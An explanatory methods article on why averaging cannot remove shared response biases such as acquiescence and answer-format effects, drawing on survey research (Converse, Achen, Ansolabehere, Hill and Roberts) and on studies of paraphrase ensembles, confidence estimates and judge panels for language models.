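# Correlated method effects that averaging cannot remove, in surveys and in language models

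## Random error, shared error and the case for averaging answers

Survey researchers usually measure an attitude by asking several questions about it and averaging the answers. They expect the random errors in individual answers, such as those from a misread word or a guess, to cancel out. Researchers who study large language models have adopted a similar practice, asking a model the same question in several wordings and averaging the results. In both cases, averaging removes only the errors that differ from answer to answer, so an error common to all the answers stays in the average at full size.

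Suppose a survey asks two people, Ana and Ben, whether they agree or disagree with ten statements about government and the economy. Agreeing always counts as support for a larger role for government, and the score is the number of agreements. Both hold moderate views and would score five if they answered carefully. Ana answers six statements carefully, agreeing with three, and guesses at the other four as if tossing a coin. She has a seven in eight chance of scoring from four to six. On a survey of forty statements, with the same proportion of guesses, her typical error would shrink from a tenth of the scale to a twentieth. Ben agrees with every statement, so he scores ten out of ten and would score forty out of forty on the longer survey.

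Each statement here is an *item*, meaning one question or statement put to a respondent. Ana's guesses produce *random error*, which is independent from item to item and so shrinks in the average as the number of items grows. Ben's habit produces a *method effect*, an error that comes from the form of the question or the way the respondent answers it, and that all items in that form share.

### Missing attitudes or noisy questions

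In political science, the case for averaging grew out of a disagreement about why people change their answers. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse examined a panel survey that had interviewed the same American voters repeatedly over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Answers from the first interview also predicted answers in the third about as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor.

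Converse concluded that many respondents had no attitude to report. His model divided the public into a core with perfectly stable opinions and the rest, who answered at random. The model fitted the answers almost exactly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. On that question, the core was less than a fifth of the electorate.

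In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) assumed that respondents have opinions but that vague wording and vague response categories scatter their answers around those opinions. After estimating this scatter and correcting for it, Achen found that nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data came from the questions rather than the respondents.

Panels with three and five waves suggest that almost all of the instability in people's answers is random fluctuation and very little is systematic change (Zaller and Feldman, 1992, *A Theory of Survey Response*). Coin tossing and noisy reports of a real opinion can both produce this pattern, which is why the dispute between the two accounts has been so hard to end.

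Survey answers are still unstable. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports tests that repeated identical two-option questions a few questions apart within the same survey. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0 percent of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tossing. Jenke and King propose that human choice is itself partly random, rather than blaming missing preferences or bad questions. In one of their experiments, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and then voted for four offices. About 45 percent mixed their votes, although picking A every time was the better strategy. Which explanation is right matters little for averaging the noise away, as long as the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next.

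### Averaging the election studies

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, accepted the measurement-error reading and tried the simplest remedy. They used panels from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and grouped the policy questions into broad areas such as government involvement in the economy and moral issues. They averaged each respondent's answers within an area into a scale, then checked how well people's positions in one interview predicted their positions in a later one. The average correlation over time was .46 for single items and .77 for the issue scales. This made the scales nearly as stable as party identification, the sense of being a Democrat or a Republican.

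The model behind the method is short. Let X be a person's true position, w_j the answer to item j, and e_j the error in that answer:

w_j = X + e_j

The average W of K such answers is X plus the average of the K errors. If the errors all have the same variance, and are uncorrelated with X and with one another, then

Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(e)/K

The variance due to the true position stays put while the variance due to error falls as 1/K. Two separate averages of K items each, both measuring the same X, will therefore correlate at

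Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(e)/K)

Ansolabehere's slides, *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, attribute about half the variance of a typical issue item to random error, compared with perhaps a seventh for party identification. When random error is half the variance, the formula gives a correlation of .50 for single items, .80 for averages of four items and .91 for averages of ten.

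In real data the correlation rises more slowly, because people's positions also change a little between interviews. On economic issues the correlation between 1990 and 1992 went from .41 with one item to .76 with 23. The formula fits both figures if it is multiplied by a constant for the true stability of opinion. True positions must then correlate at about .79 across the two years, and error must make up about 48 percent of a single item's variance. Two unknowns can always be fitted to two numbers, so the fit proves nothing by itself, but the 48 percent is reassuringly close to the half given on Ansolabehere's slides. With these estimates, a ten-item scale would reach about .72, and the last thirteen items would add about .04.

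Averaging also changed estimates of how strongly issue opinions predict votes. When the researchers entered economic items one by one into a statistical model of the 1992 presidential vote, the average coefficient was .09, and only 9 percent of the coefficients were statistically significant at the .05 level, not far above what chance would produce. The economic scale had a coefficient of .33. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since a scale's coefficient combines the weight of all its items. The drop in the coefficient on party identification, from 1.18 to .99 when scales replaced single items, is more telling. One would expect such a drop if the scales were measuring issue opinions that the noisy items had missed.

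None of this quite refutes Converse. If some people held firm views and everyone else tossed a coin on every item, the over-time correlation would rise in much the same way as more items were averaged. The coin tossers' averages would bunch up near the midpoint, and differences among people with firm views would come to dominate the variance. Ansolabehere's slides offer some evidence against such a sharp division. On averaged scales, people with little education are as consistent across issues as highly educated people are on single items. But the comparison is uneven, because only the less educated group's answers are averaged.

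### Errors that are not independent

This result assumes that the error in each item is uncorrelated with the error in every other. Without that assumption, the error term no longer falls as 1/K. The slides list vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents as the usual sources of error. An inattentive person who answers at random adds noise, but one who always ticks the first box repeats the same error across items, so the assumption can easily fail.

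*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree or say yes regardless of what the statement is. Ben has an extreme case. A milder one would push a person's answers toward agreement on every agree/disagree item, so the errors on any two of those items would be correlated.

How such a habit affects a score depends on the direction of the wording. Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of the attitude, and agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less. Ben's ten items were all forward-keyed. If five had been reverse-keyed, he would have scored five whatever he believed, although five happens to be the right score for him.

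Some respondents also lean towards an option because of its place in the list, which survey researchers call a response-order effect. If every question lists the left-wing answer first, anyone who favours first options will look more left-wing than they are, however many questions they answer. In *Decomposing Public Opinion*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) ordered the response options from left-wing to right-wing on some questions and from right-wing to left-wing on others.

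Repeating a question does not expose errors that affect the answers in the same way each time, so a stable answer may still be wrong. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. The word might well produce many more pro-life answers, but if it appears both times, there is no reason for more or fewer people to change their answers. In their experiments, they rewrote four flawed election-study items, including a double-barrelled question and two without labels on the response options. None of the rewrites significantly changed how unstable the answers were.

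For the same reason, a high correlation over time is weaker evidence than it looks. If Ben agrees with everything in 1990 and again in 1992, his scores match perfectly, and a researcher who sees only the scores will think his opinion is very firm. Achen addressed this problem in a 1975 footnote. To give liberal answers to both civil rights questions, a respondent had to agree with one and disagree with the other, and the same was true of the questions on foreign aid and isolationism. A strong habit of agreeing would have lowered the correlation within each pair. Yet these two pairs had the highest correlations of all after Achen corrected for random error. This is good evidence against a habit strong enough to swamp real opinions, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

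### From survey items to prompts

A language model continues a text, the *prompt*, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt states a claim and asks for the answer True or False, a researcher with access to these probabilities can look up the probability of "True" as the next token, called an *answer-token probability*. Irrelevant tokens always get some probability, so researchers commonly rescale the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one. For example, .45 for "True" and .15 for "False" become .75 and .25. In P(True), a widely used measure of this kind, researchers ask a model whether an answer is true and take the rescaled probability of "True" as the model's confidence.

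Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, and found that the stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence given by token probabilities. This gap is one reason to prefer token probabilities, but they are unavailable for many commercial models.

A model's confidence, read this way, can depend on how the question is worded. "Is it true that the Danube flows through Vienna?" and "Does the Danube pass through Vienna?" ask the same thing, so the model's confidence in a given answer should be about the same for both. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) require that, for a fixed answer, a good confidence estimate differ by no more than a small tolerance between any two equivalent prompts. They tested ten ways of estimating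 confidence on 11 models, and most of the methods met this requirement fairly well.

The remaining differences can still matter. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held a model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again in two other ways. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was right, and the other for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The reported confidence moved by .043 to .084 on average, depending on the model and the prompt. For between 4 and 9 percent of the answers, it crossed a threshold of .8, so a user who accepted only answers above .8 would have accepted or rejected them depending on the prompt.

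Survey researchers' practice of averaging over items is easy to apply to a language model. Each prompt is treated as an item, and the model's answers are averaged over a set of rewordings of one question, called a *paraphrase ensemble*. A person may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but a model given an identical prompt twice returns the same answer-token probability, apart from tiny numerical differences, so averaging over repeats of one prompt doesn't help. The quirks of each wording take the place of random error, and averaging removes them only to the extent that they are unrelated.

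The best evidence that averaging can work comes from Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. They tested models on 7,731 facts, with five sentence templates for each type of fact. For every candidate answer, they wrote a full statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", computed how likely the whole sentence was under the model, and rescaled the results into probabilities over the candidates. They then measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 80 percent of the answers assigned a probability of 80 percent are correct. Averaging over the five templates cut the calibration error from .114 to .034 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and from .154 to .024 for the older OPT-6.7B.

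Cancelled noise is probably only part of the reason. The average counts a template as zero whenever it leads to a different answer from the one finally chosen. A model that gives the chosen answer on four templates, with a confidence of .9 each time, and another answer on the fifth ends up at .72. The rule therefore lowers confidence wherever the wordings disagree, and the single-template scores were already overconfident. The design also left out the features most likely to cause a method effect. The models never had to say yes, agree or choose from a lettered list, so the averaging was not tested against yes/no bias or option-label bias.

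Other results hint that some errors survive averaging. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the models' stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, averaged over several prompt variants, was still 60 to 78 percentage points above their actual accuracy, because every variant shared much the same overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the same question repeatedly. One of their two models made nine mistakes, and in four of those cases three fresh attempts all produced the same wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the fault here lies in what the model has learned rather than in the form of the question, but agreement between answers did not show that they were right.

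A typical paraphrase ensemble can have the same problem. For example, five rewordings of the question about the Danube might all end by asking for Yes or No, with Yes always meaning that the claim is true. The rewordings differ in vocabulary and sentence structure, and the errors caused by those differences may well cancel in the average. But if the model is biased towards the word Yes, that bias raises all five probabilities and therefore their average.

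## What averaging does to an error that items share

In the Danube example, a bias towards Yes raised the average because all five prompts used Yes to mean that the river runs through Vienna. If two of them had instead asked whether the Danube bypasses Vienna, the same bias would have lowered the model's apparent confidence that the river runs through the city. Part of the bias would then have cancelled in the average. How much remains depends on how many prompts are worded each way, and a short mathematical model gives the amount.

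### The variance of an average

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the model to analyse questionnaires that they gave to 56 language models. A respondent's answer x to one item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and θ is the respondent's true position, which psychologists call the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b pushes a respondent's answers towards agreement if it is positive and towards disagreement if it is negative, whatever the item is about. The random error ε takes a new value for every item. In the model, θ, b and ε are independent of one another.

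Leaving noise aside, someone with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 answers 4.5 on a forward-keyed item and 2.5 on a reverse-keyed one. Before averaging, researchers recode each reverse-keyed answer x as 2m − x, its reflection around the midpoint m, so the 2.5 becomes 3.5. One answer now overstates the trait by half a point and the other understates it by the same amount, so their average is 4.

In general, a recoded answer equals θ + b + ε on a forward-keyed item and θ − b − ε on a reverse-keyed one. If a share r of the items is reverse-keyed, the biases average to (1 − r)b − rb, which is (1 − 2r)b. The average of K recoded items therefore has variance

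Var(θ) + (1 − 2r)² Var(b) + Var(ε)/K

K divides only the noise. A longer questionnaire does nothing about the middle term, which shrinks only as r approaches one half.

Suppose the trait has variance 1, the bias 0.1 and the noise 1. With no reversed items, the trait's share of the variance is 1/2.1, or .48, for a single item. It reaches .88 with 25 items but cannot exceed 1/1.1, or .91. Reversing 30 percent of the items raises that limit to .98.

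| Number of items | None reversed | 30% reversed | Half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .83 | .90 | .91 |
| 50 | .89 | .97 | .98 |
| No limit | .91 | .98 | 1.00 |

In this example, ten balanced items do as well as an unlimited number of forward-keyed ones. Even an uneven mix helps a lot. With 30 percent of the items reversed, each person's score keeps 40 percent of the pull, but because variance scales with the square, the scores keep only 16 percent of the variance that the pull would otherwise cause. The bias in this example is mild. If it varied as much between respondents as the trait does, the ceiling would be .50 with no reversed items and .86 with 30 percent reversed.

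This assumes that the pull is equally strong on regular and reverse-keyed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* gives reasons to doubt this, including that many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, which may change how acquiescence works. But a partial failure of the assumption does limited harm. If the pull on reverse-keyed items were only 60 percent as strong, a balanced scale would keep a fifth of the pull, and therefore 4 percent of the pull's variance.

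Also, balancing a scale removes the bias from the average but not from the individual answers. The Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire, has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in every scale. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* still had to include acquiescence in its statistical model to describe the individual answers adequately.

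### How many independent items an average is worth

Another way to express the damage is to ask how many independent items would do the same job. If each item's error has variance V, and the errors on any two items correlate at ρ, the average of K errors has variance V[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K. With n independent items it would be V/n. Setting these equal gives the *effective number of independent items*:

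n = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

In the example with no reversed items, each item's error is b + ε, with variance 1.1. All items share 0.1 of that variance, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is .09. Averaging 25 items then reduces error variance only as much as averaging 7.9 independent ones, and adding more items can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 11. Reverse-keying some items raises it because, after recoding, the errors of oppositely keyed items are negatively correlated. Averaging 24 items, half of them reversed, reduces error variance as much as averaging 26 independent ones, slightly more than their actual number.

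When a model's answers to a question share most of their error, averaging more of them barely reduces it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, repeatedly asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities and measured each error in powers of ten. For the median model, about 91 percent of the error variance was common to all of its answers to the same question, so thirty answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. It would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question.

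Using the median instead of the mean wouldn't have helped. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that if a rule for combining answers gives a result that rises by the same amount as every answer, the result keeps the whole common error. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. Letting copies of a model see one another's estimates and revise them didn't help either. Three rounds of this cut the spread within a team by 93 percent but left the common error almost unchanged.

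The common error in that experiment is specific to one question and may have the opposite sign on the next, so averaging over different questions would remove some of it. This makes it slightly different from b in the keying model, which is a response bias that persists across a respondent's answers.

Panels of language models that grade other models' work have a similar problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of about .21 for a panel of ten, which gives an effective number of 3.51, so a unanimous verdict is worth only three or four independent votes. For a panel of nine, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of .39 and an effective number of 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The errors on those items leaned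 toward "contradiction", which made up 51 percent of the wrong answers but was the right answer to only 16.5 percent of all items.

### Consistent and stable answers can share a bias

Researchers seldom know ρ for the errors, because they see answers and not true positions. What they usually report is *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how closely the items in a scale go together. If r̄ is the average correlation between items after recoding, then

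α = K r̄ / [1 + (K − 1) r̄]

With every item forward-keyed, the keying model turns this into

α = [Var(θ) + Var(b)] / [Var(θ) + Var(b) + Var(ε)/K]

The numerator of alpha includes variance from the bias as well as the trait. With no response bias and the variances used above, a ten-item scale has an alpha of .909, and the trait's share of the variance is also .909. Adding the bias raises alpha to .917 but lowers the trait's share to .833. Reversing five of the ten items returns the trait's share to .909. Alpha falls to .899, however, because the bias now weakens the correlations between oppositely keyed items, so a researcher who chose between these two scales by alpha would choose the one with the smaller trait share.

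Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, also found that giving the same answer to every item generally raises alpha if all the items point one way and lowers it if they don't. They applied their formula for the effect of careless answers to 33,692 completed questionnaires from a health survey of Hong Kong adolescents, and estimated that 4 to 8 percent of respondents had answered this way. A mental health scale with one item in each direction had an alpha of .33, which could have been as high as .66 after correction for careless answers.

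Their results also suggest that guessing is not always harmless. On a scale about physical functioning, around 80 percent of respondents gave the top answer to each item. Someone who ticks boxes at random will average near the middle of the scale, well below most other respondents, and will tend to score lower than them on every item. Although the individual ticks are random, the low average is a systematic difference between that person and the rest, and it can raise the correlation between items and therefore alpha.

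Whether a shared agreeing habit counts against alpha depends on what reliability means. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over imagined independent repetitions of the same test. A stable habit of agreeing would show up in every repetition, so it is part of the true score. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, use this definition to defend alpha as a lower bound on a score's repeatability. Critics who want reliability to cover only the intended trait reply that alpha can then be too high. Both sides could accept that in the ten-item example, .917 is the repeatability of the forward-keyed scale and .833 is the trait's share of its variance. It would be a mistake to report .917 as the trait's share.

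The same thing has happened with a language model as the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists, with a yes or no for each point. The version of alpha for two-valued items was .522 on the model's verdicts and .523 on the correct ones, although 4.7 percent of the model's verdicts were wrong. When Zhu simulated independent errors at the same rates, the coefficient fell to .470. The real errors clustered within questions and within answers, which made the verdicts look more consistent. Nearly all of the errors were yes verdicts on points that the answer did not contain.

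Correlations over time have the same weakness. If θ and b stay the same between two interviews and only the noise changes, two averages of forward-keyed items correlate at the value given by the formula for alpha. In the running example that is .96 for 25 items, and it approaches 1 as the scale grows, even though the trait's share levels off at .91. A steady b is a realistic assumption, because longitudinal research has found response styles to be relatively stable within individuals, according to *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*. Steady habits of answering could therefore explain part of the stability of the averaged issue scales in the American election panels.

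Ansolabehere and colleagues allowed for one kind of correlated error. In the third footnote of their 2008 paper, they let the error in an item correlate with the error in the same item at a later interview. For example, a respondent might misread the same phrase in the same way every time. This makes a single item look too stable, but the misreading is unrelated to the errors on other items, so its variance in the average shrinks as 1/K, like noise. The footnote doesn't cover acquiescence, which makes the errors on different items correlate.

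### Shifted levels and distorted correlations

The variance formula covers only differences between respondents, so it leaves out a bias that everyone has to the same degree. Such a bias still moves every score by (1 − 2r) times its size. If all respondents lean half a point towards agreement on five-point items, a scale with only forward-keyed items gives each of them a score half a point too high. This doesn't change the ranking of respondents or the scale's correlations with votes or income, but a headline about what most people support may well be wrong.

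Comparisons between groups can also mislead if the groups have different response habits. *Clusters of cultures*, an analysis of European survey questions on family values and gender roles, cites evidence that respondents in Spain, Italy and Greece acquiesce more than those in Germany, France and England. Two countries whose people hold the same views can therefore have different average scores.

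A bias that varies from person to person distorts correlations. Acquiescence makes positive correlations between items more positive and negative ones less negative, as *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains. Suppose researchers measure two unrelated traits in the same people, using forward-keyed items for both and the same variances as before. The scores will correlate at .05 with one item per trait and at .09 with 25. Averaging makes this false correlation larger because it reduces the noise that had weakened it.

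The sign of the distortion depends on the keying. With 25 items per trait and no response bias, a true correlation of .30 would show up as .29 because of noise. With the bias, it becomes .35 if both scales are forward-keyed and .18 if one of them is entirely reverse-keyed. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* describes the same pattern in organisational research, where acquiescence exaggerates relations between positively worded constructs and understates relations between inversely worded ones. Reverse-keying half the items in either scale is enough to remove the covariance due to bias, which is (1 − 2r₁)(1 − 2r₂)Var(b), where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of reversed items in each scale.

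In a study of a single language model, the main danger is that b shifts the measured level. There is only one respondent, so b is a constant, as in the Danube example. When a study compares several models, differences in b can be mistaken for differences in what the models favour.

### What the wordings have in common

The keying model covers one kind of shared error. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 monograph, covers as many kinds as a researcher chooses to vary. It divides the variance in a set of measurements among the conditions that produced them. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, defines a *facet* as a set of similar conditions of measurement, such as a set of essay topics or a set of raters. The conditions that the investigator would accept make up the *universe of admissible observations*. For a question to a language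 model, the facets might be the wording, whether Yes means that the claim is true or false, and the order of the options.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) extends the 1/K rule to each facet separately, dividing each source of error in comparing people by the number of conditions that the average covers on the facets involved. Averaging over ten prompt templates cuts the error due to templates to a tenth, but does not reduce the error due to the answer format if every template uses the same format.

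Suppose a study compares many language models on one claim. Real differences between the models have variance 1. Differences in how the models react to the answer form have variance 0.4, differences in how they react to the wording have variance 0.3, and everything else has variance 0.3. Twenty wordings in a single form leave an error of

0.4 + 0.3/20 + 0.3/20 = 0.43

so real differences make up 1/1.43, or .70, of the variance in the averages. Two wordings in each of two forms leave

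0.4/2 + 0.3/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.425

which also gives .70. Four prompts do the work of twenty because they vary the feature that matters most. Dividing the 0.4 by two assumes that the forms are a random pair from a larger set. If they are exact opposites, the pull cancels completely instead of halving, and the four prompts reach .82. Asking equally often in opposite forms for this purpose is called *counterbalancing*.

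The researcher with twenty wordings in one form would get 1.4/1.43, or .98, instead of .70. Those data can't separate a model's reaction to the form from its position on the claim, so the calculation counts both as real differences. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". Brennan's example is an essay test with several raters but only one topic. Some people write better on that topic than they would on others, and with a single topic nobody can separate this from general writing ability.

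Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Brennan describes testing organisations that cite high correlations between raters from many studies, each using a single topic that differs from study to study. Each correlation is inflated in the same way, so their average is too. A paraphrase ensemble with a fixed answer form has the same flaw. If a second ensemble of new paraphrases agreed closely with the first, that would show only that wording had little effect.

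*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) illustrates how large the neglected part can be. Hung put 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight language models through five prompt formats. Three of the models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering of the outcomes from another's depended on the format, and 12.4 percent held across formats. Hung estimated that a study would need about 38 formats to reach a generalizability coefficient (the equivalent of reliability) of .80. With so few models the exact figures are uncertain, but the share due to format stayed between 78 and 93 percent when Hung dropped any one model or any one format. The design held the deployment context constant, so it could not separate the effects of format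 and context.

### Averaging probabilities

In the keying model, the bias adds the same amount to every answer. This isn't always possible with probabilities, because they cannot exceed 1. If a language model already gives a claim a probability of .98, even a strong bias towards Yes cannot raise it by .10.

The usual way to handle such limits is to let the pull act on the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which can take any value. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability. Researchers have fitted a model of this kind to language models' answers to moral dilemmas. Let P be the probability of the answer that supports the claim:

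P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

In this formula θ is the model's *stance*, meaning what it favours once the pulls of the question's form are removed, and zero is neutral. Here m is now the pull of the form, not a midpoint. It has a plus sign when the pull favours the claim and a minus sign when the form is reversed. The scale s sets how sharply the probability responds, and a small s puts most probabilities close to 0 or 1.

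If θ = 0.2, m = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the probability without any pull would be σ(2), or .88. It is σ(6), or .998, in the form that favours the claim and σ(−2), or .12, in the reversed form. The average of these two probabilities is .56. Averaging the log-odds, 6 and −2, instead gives 2, which converts back to .88.

| Probability without the pull | Form favours the claim | Form reversed | Average of the two probabilities |
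|---|---|---|---|
| .62 | .99 | .03 | .51 |
| .88 | .998 | .12 | .56 |
| .97 | .999 | .38 | .69 |

All three rows use the same m and s, with stances of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.35, and in each row averaging the log-odds recovers the value in the first column. If the pull is equally strong in both forms, the balanced average of probabilities is always on the right side of .5 but closer to .5 than it should be, and a stronger pull brings it closer still. With a pull of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the .88 would come out as .84, which hardly matters.

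A balanced average of .56 is therefore hard to read as a level of confidence. It might come from a model that gives .56 in both forms and is close to neutral, or from one that gives .998 and .12 because it has a clear stance but a stronger pull. A user who accepted only answers above .8 would reject both averages. Reporting the two forms separately distinguishes these cases. The .56 is exactly the chance that the model supports the claim if a coin toss chooses the form, which is useful for predicting behaviour over a mix of forms but is a poor measure of the stance.

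An ensemble of paraphrases that all use one form would do worse than either kind of balanced average. In this example it would settle at .998 or .12, depending on which form the researcher chose.

Averaging log-odds is an unreliable fix when answers are *saturated*, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that the researcher can't tell from the data how close. Suppose the researcher has the .998 only to two decimals, as 1.00. Its log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to substitute a smaller number, and the final answer depends on that arbitrary choice. Substituting .99 gives a final answer of .79, substituting .999 gives .92, and substituting .9999 gives .97.

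Estimating the probability from repeated answers has the same problem. At a true probability of .998, a hundred sampled answers have an 82 percent chance of all being the same. If a study records just one answer in each form, it gets a yes for the claim and a no against it, and can report only that the forms disagree. Even with exact probabilities, the log-odds method works only if the pull adds the same amount to the log-odds in both forms. The method also magnifies small irregularities in probabilities near 0 or 1. The step from .995 to .999 is about as large in log-odds as the step from .50 to .83.

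### A claim and its negation

The simplest way to reverse a yes/no question is to ask about the opposite claim. For a claim p, a researcher asks the model whether p is true and, separately, whether not-p is true, and combines the answers as

½[P(yes to p) + 1 − P(yes to not-p)]

If the model gives a probability of .90 to Yes for the claim and .30 to Yes for its negation, the estimate is .80. This is the way Meyer, Garcia and Wulff estimate a trait, by taking half the difference between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers and adding the midpoint, with the midpoint set at one half. Their matching estimate of the bias becomes

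½[P(yes to p) + P(yes to not-p) − 1]

which is .10 here. A positive value means a pull towards Yes and a negative value a pull towards No.

The estimate cancels anything that favours the word Yes equally in both questions. If every prompt lists Yes before No, it also cancels any preference for the first option, although the researcher can't then tell how much of the bias comes from the word and how much from its position. It does not cancel errors that affect only one of the questions, such as missing the word "not".

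Because this estimate is an average of probabilities, it shrinks strong stances towards .5, as already described. In the logistic example, the model would give Yes a probability of .998 for the claim and .88 for its negation, so the estimate is .56 and the bias is .44. A model that gave Yes a probability of .56 for the claim and .44 for its negation would have the same estimate with no bias, so researchers need to report the bias with the estimate.

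## Experiments that change how survey questions are asked

People notice when they are asked about a claim and then about its negation, and they may try to be consistent, so survey researchers usually put the two questions to different people. In a *split-ballot experiment*, they divide a sample at random and give each group a different form of the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from sampling error, so any difference between their answers that is larger than sampling error must come from the form of the question.

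Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many such experiments for their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one of them, 60 percent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States. Other respondents were given the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57 percent agreed. A third group had to choose between the two explanations, and 46 percent blamed individuals. The agree/disagree form could therefore produce a majority for either side, depending on which statement respondents were given.

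If everyone answered consistently, agreement with two contradictory statements would total no more than 100 percent, but agreement with these two totaled 117 percent. The extra 17 points equal the share of people who would agree with both statements minus the share who would disagree with both, so at least 17 percent would agree with both. The totals would be the same whether 17 percent agreed with both and nobody disagreed with both, or 57 percent agreed with both and 40 percent disagreed with both. Nobody answered both questions, so the data can't distinguish between these cases. A split-ballot experiment measures how much a question's form changes the average answer, and researchers can compare that change between groups, such as graduates and non-graduates, but they can't tell which individuals would have answered the other form differently.

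If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both forms, each form is off by half the gap, or 8.5 points here. Published figures often give the whole gap. For example, in a 1999 review, the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick put the average effect of acquiescence at about 10 percent, because across ten studies 52 percent of people agreed with a statement and 42 percent disagreed with its opposite.

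### Conspiracy theories and the word True

A habit of agreeing inflates estimates of a belief most when few people hold it. Suppose 5 percent of the public believe a conspiracy theory and a tenth of people, believers or not, say True to any statement. On a true/false question about the theory, 14.5 percent will answer True, nearly three times the share who believe it.

Almost all research on false or conspiratorial beliefs is open to acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, reviewed 28 published studies of such beliefs and found that all but one used agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false questions. They then asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, political facts and democratic norms, in six surveys. For each person and each question, they randomly chose either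 the original statement or a reversed one, such as "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". They counted True to the original, or False to the reversal, as endorsing the claim, and "not sure" as not endorsing it.

On all but one of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the claim in its original form. Some of the gaps were large:

| Claim | Endorsed in the original form | Endorsed in the reversed form |
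|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused in the third debate to say whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The FBI and debate claims are true, so the bias also makes the public look better informed than it is. The gap ran in the other direction on only one question, which asked whether the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and there it was 12.5 points.

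Clumsily reversed questions do not explain the bias, because the bias was no smaller on the 35 questions whose two forms differed by little more than the word "not". It averaged 8.9 points on those questions and 7.3 on the rest. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove it.

Hill and Roberts recommend asking both forms and averaging the recoded results, which gives the balanced estimate described earlier for a claim and its negation. They point out that this assumes the habit of saying True shifts the results by the same amount in both forms. The assumption can fail badly for rare beliefs, because the habit turns many non-believers into apparent believers in one form but hides only a few believers in the other. In the example with 5 percent believers, the original question finds 14.5 percent. The reversed question would find 4.5 percent, because a tenth of the believers would say True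 to the denial. The average is 9.5 percent, still almost double the true figure. Hill and Roberts also recommend reporting the two forms separately, which at least makes the problem visible.

The size of the bias depends heavily on who answers. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated part of the American study in August 2025. The gap between forms, about 15 points in the original data, was 12 points on the same online survey platform and 5 points on a panel with better-quality respondents. Careless respondents on the original platform must have favoured True rather than clicked at random, because someone who picks True half the time endorses the claim equally often in both forms.

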